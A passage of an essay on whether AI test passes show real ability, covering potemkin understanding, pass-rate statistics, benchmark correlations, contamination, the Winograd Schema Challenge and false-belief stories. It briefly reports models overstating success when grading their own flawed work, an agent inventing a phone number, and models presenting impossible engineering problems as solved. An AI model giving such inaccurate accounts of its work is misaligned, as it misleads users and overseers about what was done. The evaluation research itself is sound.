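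The post is less fair about the numbers. It calls the doubling a way to make them look bigger and halves all three rates to undo it, which gives 0.28, 0.20 and 0.20. But Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification rate in that experiment, so halving the other two makes the models seem to fail at generating and editing half as often as they did.

Mancoridis and colleagues accept that one definition may be too little to show understanding. They would not trust a student who could state the quadratic formula until the student had applied it a few times. They therefore simulated larger keystones, in which a model had to define a concept and classify several examples correctly. They then checked its answers to ten further questions. The larger keystones helped only modestly. This partly answers the objection about memorised definitions, because a model cannot pass the larger test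 by reciting. But the simulation added only classification questions, and a teacher might want to see a student do more than classify examples.

### Models that disagreed with themselves

A model might fail to apply a concept because it has a consistent but wrong idea of it, or because it has no consistent idea at all. To tell these apart, the researchers asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. As before, they doubled the rate of disagreement. The doubled rate averaged 0.22 across nine models, so the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases.

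Incoherence scores varied widely around the average. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 and OpenAI's o3-mini 0.03. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 still had a failure rate of 0.47 for classifying and 0.52 for editing, so incoherence can hardly explain most of its failures, though it may explain many of GPT-4o's. DeepSeek-R1 may have had stable misconceptions, or its judgments may have been at odds with the labels.

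The researchers then automated the search for potemkins, so that they would not need experts to label examples:

1. They gave a model a question from MMLU and checked its answer against the key.
2. If the answer was right, the model wrote five more questions about the same concept.
3. The model answered each new question, and also wrote a slightly wrong answer to it.
4. In a separate query, the same model graded the answers.

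Each grade that differed from what it should have been counted as a potemkin. About 31% of grades did, which gives an overall rate of 0.62 after doubling.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe this as a lower bound. When the model marks its own answer as wrong, it misunderstood something either when it answered or, if the answer was correct, when it graded. In one example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they would be third cousins, then rejected the answer when grading it. The method misses cases where the model makes a mistake and then approves it.

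The same thing can happen in mutation testing. *Fault-Based Testing* describes a program for converting line endings that one of its authors used regularly and believed to be correct. A test that should have distinguished a mutant from the original did not, because both programs failed in the same way. Comparing the output with the correct answer would have revealed the fault at once.

Models also seem to overrate their own flawed work quite often. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested leading models on several stages of reasoning about unfamiliar physical laws, including one that made force equal to mass times velocity. When a model failed at least one stage of a trial, it then overstated its success at least two-thirds of the time. The three sets of laws produced only 6, 9 and 15 such trials, so the exact rate is uncertain,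 but self-grading cannot replace an outside check.

The 31% is therefore a reasonable lower bound on how often the models made some error, but not every error shows that a model misunderstands the concept. A model could understand family relationships but lose count of the generations. Neither this method nor a single wrong answer in an ordinary exam can distinguish such a slip from a misconception.

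Incoherent models are also a problem for the theory, because an interpretation is a function that gives each question one fixed answer. A model that calls a poem a haiku in one conversation and says the same poem isn't one in the next has no single interpretation for a keystone set to identify. It may also get the keystone questions right by luck, and the next section calculates how likely that is.

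### Later studies of the gap

Later work has found similar gaps in newer models, though none of the studies below reran the original benchmark. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three small open models on stories about what people believe and do. On one set of stories, Llama-3.1-8B recognised a character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but predicted the character's behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have given about 50%, so the model leaned systematically towards the wrong answer.

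Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised its score for predicting behaviour to 63.2%. This suggests that part of the gap came from how the model was prompted, though Saxena and colleagues caution that the improvement does not prove the model already had the necessary knowledge. Showing the model a related question with its answer also made it much better at predicting behaviour, but its accuracy in judging whether behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. The gap was small on a second set of stories, and on a third, one model was better at applying what it knew than at recognising states of mind.

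*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) found an even wider gap in a game where competing sellers choose their locations. GPT-4.1-mini usually described the right strategy in about 30% of cases but carried it out in only one of 135. The newer GPT-5-mini did better, and under one of the five experimental conditions it described and carried out the right strategy equally often, 25.9% of the time. The results for that condition still list a gap in 14.8% of cases, which seems to mean that the model sometimes described the right strategy without following it and sometimes followed it without describing it. If so, a correct description did not reliably indicate correct action, even when the two rates matched.

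Some evidence suggests that this kind of failure becomes rarer as models improve. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) tested models on engineering problems that a hidden flaw made impossible. One of the weaker models noted the flaw in eight replies, but in five of them it still gave figures for a physically impossible state, such as the forces in a structure under a load that would already have made it collapse. Newer models rejected more of the flawed problems. Of the 24 problems that both Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 answered, Sonnet 5.5 did better on 19 and worse on none.

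The original failure rates are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the distinction behind them is still useful. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can apply an idea should ask it to do so.

### Whether models must make human mistakes

Mancoridis and colleagues show that exams designed for people are valid for models if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do (F_l = F_h). This condition is stronger than necessary, though they sometimes write as if the exams could be valid only when it holds.

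It would be enough, for example, for models to hold only some of the interpretations that people hold. Models could even have wrong interpretations that no person would have, as long as each one led to a wrong answer on the keystone set. If the machine in the table had accepted the two-line poem but rejected the one about a printer, its interpretation would still be inhuman, but question C would have exposed it. The keystone set works as long as no wrong interpretation in F_l agrees with the correct one on every question in S. Mancoridis and colleagues mention this weaker condition as the assumption that there are no potemkins.

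The weaker condition is also less informative, because saying that a keystone test works if there are no potemkins is nearly circular. By contrast, one could look for evidence that F_l = F_h by comparing the mistakes of people and models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) made such a comparison for everyday reasoning. People did fairly badly and often made errors similar to the models', including on pairs of questions that differed by a single word. In 15 of 22 combinations of topic and question format, Gemma-4-12B agreed with individual participants about as closely as participants agreed with one another.

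These results make models look more human, and people less coherent, than the haiku example implies. But a keystone test isn't valid just because models and people make broadly similar errors. In the invented table, the machine agrees with the correct human interpretation on three of four questions but differs on the one that matters. The correlation between models and people across many questions can be high even if a model occasionally makes a mistake that no examiner would think to check for.

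F_l is also defined broadly, as the set of interpretations that any possible language model might have, whereas an evaluator usually wants to know about one system. If GPT-4o has a potemkin, the test is not valid for every model, but it may still be valid for a newer one. The relevant question is which mistakes the system being tested might plausibly make, given what people know about it and closely related models.

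We can also ask whether a hand-built test can stand for a whole ability. A person who writes a working compiler must understand a great deal about programming, so for people this one task can stand for much of the wider ability. Many misunderstandings would make a machine fail it too, but a task can expose only those that affect whether the machine meets its success criterion. The App Store agent's invented phone number did not stop Apple from publishing the app, so publication alone could not have revealed it.

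*Fault-Based Testing* recommends basing assumptions about software errors on data about real faults instead of guesses. Evaluators of AI agents could collect mistakes from logs and choose tasks that an agent would fail if it made those mistakes. They would have to update the collection for new models, which may make different mistakes.

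## How much a small number of passes tells, in figures

Even if a task would expose every mistake that matters, a pass may still be luck, since the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Elementary statistics shows how often a system could fail and still pass a given number of times by luck, and how much a pass should change anyone's mind about the system's general ability. The calculations are short, but deciding whether their assumptions fit the test is harder.

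### From passes to a success rate

Suppose a system succeeds at some kind of task with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of the next. Its chance of passing *n* times in a row is then *p*^*n*. To see which success rates are hard to square with *n* straight passes, an evaluator can look for the value of *p* that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

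*p*^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

This value is the one-sided 95% lower bound. If the true rate were any lower, the run of passes would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

| Passes, with no failures | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

The bound is a cautious minimum. A system that passes its only test may well succeed nearly every time, but one pass does not rule out a success rate of one in fifteen. A single failure also lowers the bound considerably, from 74% for ten passes in ten tries to 61% for nine.

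The App Store agent completed one full run, which supports a lower bound of only 5% on its success rate, at 95% confidence. Raising that bound to 95% would take 59 published apps without a failure. That would cost about $58,000, and Apple would have to review every app.

Each bound applies only to the population the attempts came from. Ten passes on one task support a rate of at least 74% on that task. To support a transfer claim in the same way, an evaluator would have to draw ten tasks at random from the whole class. People who build tests by hand rarely do that, because they pick tasks that look interesting and are practical to run.

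The attempts may not be independent either. If one hidden factor determines every result, such as a hint in the scaffold that gives away the hard step, the attempts will all succeed or all fail. Ten passes then provide no more information than one, and the bound drops back to 5%.

### One success in several tries

A system with a 50% success rate has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five tries and a 3% chance of passing all five. It would be true to say that such a system can do the task, even though it fails half the time.

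To estimate a system's success rate from its published passes, readers need to know how many attempts it made. If they know only that it succeeded at least once in five tries, the lower bound on its success rate is about 1%. If it passed all five, the bound is 55%. If it passed twenty out of twenty, the standard that Microsoft's ThinkingBox sets, the bound is 86%.

Even a complete record of a few attempts can leave the success rate very uncertain. Exactly one pass in five tries is compatible with any rate from about 1% to 66%, allowing a 5% risk of error at each end.

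### How far a pass should change one's mind

The lower bound ignores whatever people knew before the test. Bayes' rule takes it into account. The rule is easiest to use with odds, in which a probability of 20% becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25:

odds after a pass = odds before it × (chance that a generally able system passes ÷ chance that a narrow system passes)

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system has the general ability, and that a system with the ability would pass the test 90% of the time. A narrow system, which lacks the general ability, could pass only for some other reason, such as having practised that one task. If a narrow system would pass 5% of the time, a pass is 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18 times as likely from a system with the ability. A pass therefore raises the odds that the new system has the ability from 0.25 to 4.5, a probability of 82%.

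The table repeats the calculation for tests that a narrow system finds easier. Every row starts from 20%.

| Chance that a narrow system passes | Probability of general ability after one pass | After two passes | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 99% | 3% |
| 30% | 43% | 69% | 3% |
| 80% | 22% | 24% | 11% |

A pass in the bottom row is very weak evidence, and it would take 25 of them to reach the 82% that a single pass gives in the top row. An evaluator with money for more runs might therefore do better to spend it on making the test harder to pass without general ability. Even the figures for two passes may be too high, because they are calculated as if the passes were independent, and a narrow system that has memorised one task in a family may have memorised the others as well.

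The last column assumes good elicitation. If a faulty tool made an able system fail half the time, a failure in the top row would lower the probability only from 20% to 12%.

People who agree about every detail of a test can still draw different conclusions from it if they started with different probabilities. On the test in the top row, one pass moves one person from 5% to 49% and another from 50% to 95%. Some of the dispute over the AI-built compiler may have come from different starting probabilities, as well as from vagueness about what the experiment measured.

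The calculation has two weaknesses. It divides systems into two types, when a real system may have the ability in some settings and lack it in others. The result also depends heavily on the chance that a narrow system would pass, which nobody knows and evaluators can only estimate by investigating how a system might succeed without the ability. The figures are still useful because they show that a task's difficulty, which is what people usually notice, is not enough to make a pass strong evidence. For example, a very hard task with a published solution belongs in the bottom row.

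### Attempts that nobody reports

Suppose a developer tries a system on 20 tasks, and the system has a 10% chance of passing each. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If the developer publishes only a pass, readers will see an impressive result from a system that fails nine times in ten.

Bayes' rule shows how much unreported failures matter. Suppose a narrow system passes each task 10% of the time, an able one passes 90% of the time, and the probability of general ability again starts at 20%. A pass on a single task named in advance would raise that probability to 69%. If readers learn only that the system passed at least one of 20 tasks, the probability rises to just 22%, because a narrow system would pass at least one 88% of the time. The published run could be identical in both cases, and its logs could pass any inspection.

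This can happen without dishonesty. If 20 teams each try one task and only the successful teams write about it, the calculation is the same.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) cites work by Singh and colleagues showing that selective reporting of results from commercial models distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on which answers people prefer. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, which would make even the full set of public models a biased sample. Selection can also make AI look worse than it is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, suggests in its essay *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that benchmarks on which the top models score poorly tend to attract more attention.

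Evaluators can fix this by naming the task and the success criterion in advance and reporting every attempt, including dry runs. The App Store evaluators disclosed their dry runs, so readers can at least count the attempts.

### Whether scores on different tasks rise together

Claiming that ability transfers requires some reason to expect that a system that passes one task will do well on another. The results of many models on many benchmarks may provide one.

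Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two models on one benchmark will also be better on the other about 80% of the time at a correlation of 0.79, and about 75% of the time at 0.68. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

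This agreement between benchmarks motivated the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which also estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty. The index now draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI.

Other researchers have used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden quantities that could explain why scores correlate. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied it to twelve benchmarks, using the 96 model configurations (models with particular settings, such as how long they reason) that had a score on every one. The largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of all the variation among 156 models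 on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the general factor's usual share in people at 40 to 60%, so at first glance, abilities seem more closely linked in AI models than in people.

Results on some tasks can also help to predict results on a new one. Kearns took 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult questions for language models, and hid each in turn. Each method was used to predict the top fifth of models' scores on the hidden task after being fitted to the rest. The average squared error was 3.56 using model size alone and 1.47 using results on the other 18 tasks. Kearns's own method, which used both, had an error of 1.16, but its improvement over 1.47 was not statistically significant. These results are encouraging for transfer claims in general, but the predictions drew on 18 other tasks, while a hand-built test often supplies only one.

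### Why the correlations may not mean a shared ability

Much of the agreement between benchmarks may come from comparing old, small models with new, large ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, and one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the largest factor. Removing the effect of date cut that factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set before the analysis. When Kearns removed the effect of model size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

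Correlations also vary widely around these averages. Before any adjustment, the correlation was 0.93 between two of Kearns's tasks that involve recalling details from lists, but 0.11 between two others, Sports Understanding and Web of Lies. A median correlation therefore doesn't show whether a pass on one task can be extended to its neighbour, because that depends on which of these pairs the two tasks resemble.

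*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models improve across the board because customers want many abilities and developers fund the work on all of them.

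In the deep world, passing a hand-built test on a demanding task that the developers had never considered would be good evidence for the transfer claim. In the contingent world, the system would be likely to succeed at a neighbouring task only if someone had worked on that task too. The engineering claim could still be true there even if none of the system's abilities were general, because developers could have a reliable, general method for collecting data and training a model on whatever they choose.

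Epoch AI's essay finds a little evidence for the contingent world. In its data, one component captured about half of the variation in scores. A second component, only borderline significant, distinguished models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. The models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Claude, hence the "Claudiness" in the title. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and that work apparently did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The essay proposes a better test, finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data.

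Several other studies have found abilities diverging. Krakauer followed four benchmarks over time and found that one component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The later figure comes from four models, and Krakauer accepts that this is too few to confirm a change. Saturation may also have lowered the figure, since scores bunched near the maximum leave little variation to correlate.

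In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger sample of over 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. They found a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark, and larger models sometimes did better on one benchmark but worse on another. They also note that many of the entries were modified copies of a few base models. The sample therefore provides much less evidence than 4,000 independent models would, just as ten attempts that all depend on one hint provide no more evidence than one.

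In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared models on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The model with the higher puzzle score was not always the one people preferred. A newer example is a benchmark in which models repeatedly play a complicated board game. As of July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence that the models learned from experience, while their scores on many other benchmarks were rising quickly.

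Zhu tested whether a single score leaves out information. Four of the twelve benchmarks were meant to reflect paid work or the use of tools over many steps. Zhu hid each of the four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, summarised as either one general factor or three factors. Three factors predicted slightly better than one with linear methods, which fitted the data best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. Zhu also looked for a separate factor behind the four benchmarks and found none. A single score therefore probably loses some information, but the loss is small and depends on the method of analysis.

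### Correlation and difficulty

Even if two tasks are perfectly linked, a system that passes one may fail the other because the other is harder. Suppose half of all systems can do task A, a tenth can do task B, and every system that can do B can also do A. Then only one in five of the systems that can do A can also do B. The same may be true of the App Store agent and the later research experiment, where the skills may be closely related but the research harder.

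Correlations can also miss abilities altogether. ADeLe Team, whose own method is described below, explains that factor analysis will not find an ability that nearly every model of a generation has, or that nearly every model lacks, because such an ability produces no differences between models. Published studies disagree on whether models have one, two or three underlying abilities, which the group blames on changing sets of models and benchmarks that are too narrow. It similarly criticises the Epoch Capabilities Index because its scale depends on which models and benchmarks it includes. Epoch AI itself warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score on the index despite being very capable in its own field.

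### What a benchmark's average can hide

Although a few passes are weak evidence of general ability, a few questions can reproduce a model's score on a benchmark with thousands, partly because the questions are sampled at random. A model that gets 80% on a whole benchmark will usually get between 72% and 88% on 100 randomly chosen questions from it.

Choosing questions carefully works better, because questions often fall into groups that a model tends to get all right or all wrong. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions in groups of 600, 300 and 100, and every earlier model got each group entirely right or entirely wrong. Three questions, one from each group and weighted by the group's size, would recover each model's full score exactly. Real groups are less tidy, so researchers use more questions and accept some error. The 2024 project tinyBenchmarks is a well-known early example of this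 approach.

Such a subset estimates a model's average score on one benchmark, which is much less than measuring an ability. If the full benchmark measures the wrong thing, so will the subset. The method also relies on patterns in earlier models' answers to all the questions, and a new model may not fit them. For instance, it may have memorised the chosen question but none of the other 599 in its group. A hand-built test has no larger set behind it, so nobody can check whether publishing an app represents 600 other software tasks without running systems on those tasks.

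The average may not be worth recovering anyway. In *Not a Number* (2022), Burnell, Burden and colleagues imagine an agent that finds its way to a reward in 50 of 100 trials. An evaluator then adds 1,000 trials in which the reward is directly in front of the agent. If it passes them all, it has succeeded in 1,050 of 1,100 trials, and its score has risen from 50% to 95% although it is no better at finding its way. The new score also looks more precise because it is based on eleven times as many trials.

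Burnell and colleagues also describe two self-driving cars that complete the same share of their journeys safely. One drives almost perfectly in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The other copes with any weather but occasionally crashes for no apparent reason. An owner could use the first car safely by not driving it in fog, but would not know when to trust the second. The bounds at the start of this section treat both cars alike because they assume a single success rate. Ten safe trips in sunshine would support a bound of 74% for either car, which would be badly misleading for the first car on a foggy night.

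### Measuring tasks and systems on the same scales

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) tries to deal with difficulty directly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, wrote 18 rubrics, each used to rate one kind of demand a question makes, on a scale from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it would take a person, since these can make a question harder without requiring more of any ability.

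The method works in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people.
2. Fifteen models answered the questions.
3. For each model and scale, the researchers plotted the success rate at each level of demand, leaving out questions that demanded more of something else. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
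4. For each model, they trained a separate program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly.

The resulting profiles can explain seemingly contradictory results by separating abilities that a single "reasoning" score would mix together. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four benchmarks that all supposedly tested reasoning. Its measured abilities were 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question on the first benchmark, GSM8K, required only levels 2 and 1 respectively, while questions on the last, the hard version of OlymMATH, often required 4 or 5. The third, GPQA, required less reasoning than the second but much more scientific knowledge.

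Measured ability should also stay the same when the mix of questions changes. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe a large Llama model that got 62% on one selection of science questions. Repeating the hardest of them 500 times would lower its average to below 40%, but its measured ability would remain at 4.3. The 1,000 easy trials in the navigation example wouldn't change the agent's measured ability either, because they would only add trials at a low level of demand, where it already succeeded.

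Zhou and colleagues measured the predictions with AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

| What the program predicted | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
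| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

A model's average accuracy has an AUROC of 0.5 for predicting which questions it will answer correctly, because it assigns every question the same chance of success. A language model trained on the text of the questions matched ADeLe on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks, and it fell further behind ADeLe on new benchmarks. ADeLe's ratings seem to capture something about difficulty that carries over from one task to another, as a transfer claim requires.

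An evaluator could apply the same idea to a hand-built test by rating the demands of both the task and its neighbours. If submitting an app demands little reasoning about other people's intentions and negotiating with a dissatisfied client demands a lot, passing the first is poor evidence for the second, however similar the two look. The inference is safer if the neighbouring task demands no more of any ability. Zhou and colleagues also found that a smaller selection of questions, ADeLe-Light, gave nearly the same profiles for all fifteen models, though they needed the full set to choose it.

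The method has so far been used on text questions, which are much shorter than the tasks in most hand-built tests. Zhou and colleagues had few questions above level 5, and they expect that open-ended tasks and tasks for agents may need more advanced grading. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, which newer systems have since overtaken. On new benchmarks, AUROC also fell most for the reasoning models, by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The leading models are now all reasoning models, so the figure of 0.75 may be optimistic for them, and someone would need to repeat the study with harder questions to check.

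## Passes that come from memory, practice or shortcuts

A system can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. It may have seen the test, or something very similar, during training. Its developers may have trained it for that kind of task. Or the test may contain a clue its authors overlooked.

### Three ways around the intended ability

Contamination, where test material appears in a model's training data, is often the hardest of these to rule out. Developers train language models on text from across the web, where many tests are also published. The science journalist Ananya notes in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that OpenAI acknowledged finding parts of two benchmarks in GPT-4's training data. Most developers disclose much less, so outsiders usually can't check for contamination.

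A model can also benefit from practice on similar problems without seeing the test. Nouha Dziri and colleagues, whose work Ananya describes, trained GPT-3 on almost all multiplication problems up to four digits by two. It was nearly perfect on problems it had seen in training but did poorly on new ones. In related tests, models sometimes got the right product despite wrong intermediate steps, which suggests they were partly recalling answers.

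A system can pass a test by using a clue its examiners overlooked, and so do an easier task than the one they had in mind. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, the computer scientist Mitchell gives the example of a system that classified photographs of skin cancers. It relied partly on whether the picture included a ruler, which was less likely in photographs of harmless growths.

In all these cases the narrow claim is still true, since the system did the task. The transfer claim loses the most support. The engineering claim may still hold if the model passed through practice, because developers who trained it for one task might be able to train it for others in the same way. But if the model passed by recalling an answer or using a clue, its success is weak evidence about their method.

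### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense made of short puzzles about pronouns. He developed it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The name comes from Terry Winograd, who published this example in 1972:

*The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.*

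Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", they take it to mean the demonstrators. People seem to work this out from what they know about protests and why officials refuse permits, so it was natural to assume that a machine would need the same knowledge.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, list six rules for writing such a pair, which they call a schema:

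- The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
- Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
- The pronoun naturally refers to a different noun phrase in each sentence.
- The meanings of single words do not settle the matter. A sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they were pregnant" breaks this rule, since pills can't be pregnant.
- Nor does the frequency with which words occur together. "Racecar" and "fast" often do, so a puzzle that depends on which vehicle was going fast is not allowed.
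- Both sentences sound natural, and people understand them easily.

The examiners planned to pick one sentence from each pair at random. A system that always chose the nearest noun would then get half the answers right on average, because that choice is correct for one sentence and wrong for the other. The same is true of any clue that does not involve the word that differs between the two sentences.

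Davis wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, at about three schemas an hour. The standard version has 273 sentences, which is small for a benchmark but enough to distinguish people, who get about 95% right, from the programs of the time, which did little better than chance.

### How language models came to pass

The best of six systems scored 58% on 60 related pronoun puzzles at the Winograd Schema Challenge's only formal competition, in 2016. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first better-than-chance result on the original collection came in 2018, at 57.1%. Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team had reached 90.1% by November.

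The successful systems were language models trained on huge amounts of text. Such a model can solve a pronoun puzzle by replacing the pronoun with each noun phrase and choosing the more probable sentence. The best results came after developers also trained the models on thousands of similar puzzles.

Memory of the exact sentences cannot explain all of this success. In June 2019 a system scored 89.0% on a version of the challenge with test items from a previously unreleased collection. But another set of pronoun puzzles, which developers used for training, included six that were nearly the same as puzzles in the standard collection.

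Some of the puzzles also contained clues. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a system can choose the roof without understanding the accident. Pairing the sentences doesn't prevent this, because the clue is in the word that changes. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that 37 of the 273 sentences had such clues. A system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, about the same as the 2018 result but far below 90%.

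Less obvious clues seem to have helped too. In a 2021 study that Ananya describes, Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave the language model RoBERTa nonsensical versions of the sentences, which people would not be expected to answer correctly. The model still chose the answer marked correct at least 60% of the time. In some cases it had scored over 80% on the real sentences, so clues could account for perhaps a third of its advantage over guessing.

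Elazar and colleagues also blamed lax scoring. A system that ignores the changed word and gives the same answer to both sentences in a pair scores 50% if each answer counts separately, but zero if it has to get both right. Their third explanation was that models had picked up knowledge and patterns of reasoning from large training sets. When the researchers adjusted the task, the training and the scoring to deal with these problems, the models did much worse.

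### A larger set with fewer clues

WinoGrande, released in 2019, was an attempt to make a harder and much larger version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. According to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), Sakaguchi and colleagues paid online workers to write about 44,000 puzzles, giving them random topics from how-to articles so that the sentences would not all sound alike. Other workers checked that the puzzles were hard but not ambiguous.

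The researchers then filtered out puzzles that a system could solve from patterns in the dataset as a whole. They used RoBERTa to turn each puzzle into a list of numbers, trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, and removed puzzles that more than 75% of the classifiers got right. The classifiers were too simple to reason about trees and roofs, so their success suggested that something in the wording gave the answer away. After many rounds of filtering, 12,282 puzzles remained.

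*WinoWhat* (2025) reports that people scored 94% on WinoGrande when it came out, about the same as on the original Winograd Schema Challenge. The best model's score fell from over 90% to 79.1%. This is good evidence that the earlier score overstated what models could do, since the new puzzles were hardly any harder for people. But part of the drop may have come from WinoGrande's filter, which removed the items that were easiest for RoBERTa and probably for similar models.

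Kocijan and colleagues say that WinoGrande's puzzles often break the original rules, and that some have no twin sentence, so they lose the protection that pairing gave. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 87.5% on the test.

### What the challenge's creators concluded

Davis and Morgenstern, who helped create the Winograd Schema Challenge, wanted a test that was easy for people, easy to mark and an adequate test of common sense. In "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge" (2022), which they co-wrote, Kocijan and colleagues conclude that it met the first two aims but not the third.

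One mistake was assuming that machines must solve a problem the way people do. Another was using a narrow test to stand in for a very broad ability. The puzzles barely touch on crafts or farming, omit ethical questions, and include only one schema about what people know about each other's beliefs. Even a perfect score achieved without clues would have left these areas largely untested.

Kocijan and colleagues also regret how much they valued easy marking. Several researchers had suggested making systems explain their answers, but the organisers could not find a clear way to grade explanations. Later, models that chose the right noun phrase often could not pick the right explanation for it.

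In 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had written to Davis, warning that the challenge would attract clever engineers who would solve this one kind of puzzle without working on the problem of understanding.

This evidence doesn't show that the models lacked common sense. Kocijan and colleagues point out that Elazar's analysis covered models trained on labelled examples, not the later ones that succeeded without such training. Their own examples of AI failing at everyday reasoning date from 2022, and systems have improved enormously since. The history does show that experts can design a test carefully, find that no machine comes close to passing, and still be wrong about what a pass would mean.

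### Stories about false beliefs

Psychologists use short stories to test whether children have a *theory of mind*, the ability to keep track of what other people think, know and want. In the best-known type, a character has a false belief. A child who answers from the facts of the story will be wrong, so a correct answer seems to require thinking about the character's mind.

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave several language models stories about people with false beliefs. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate, while correctly stating that it contains popcorn. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 gave a 98% probability that John thinks the cat is still in the basket. Kosinski concluded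 that the best models performed about as well as nine-year-old children.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed small details of the same two stories. The table gives the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to its answer about what the character believes.

| Change to the story | Sensible answer | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate, 95% |
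| Sam cannot read | No reason to say chocolate | Chocolate, 98% |
| A friend tells Sam about the popcorn, and she believes the friend | Popcorn | Chocolate, 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate, 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | New place | Old place, 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | New place | Old place, 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | New place | Old place, 97% |
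| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | New place | Old place, 99% |

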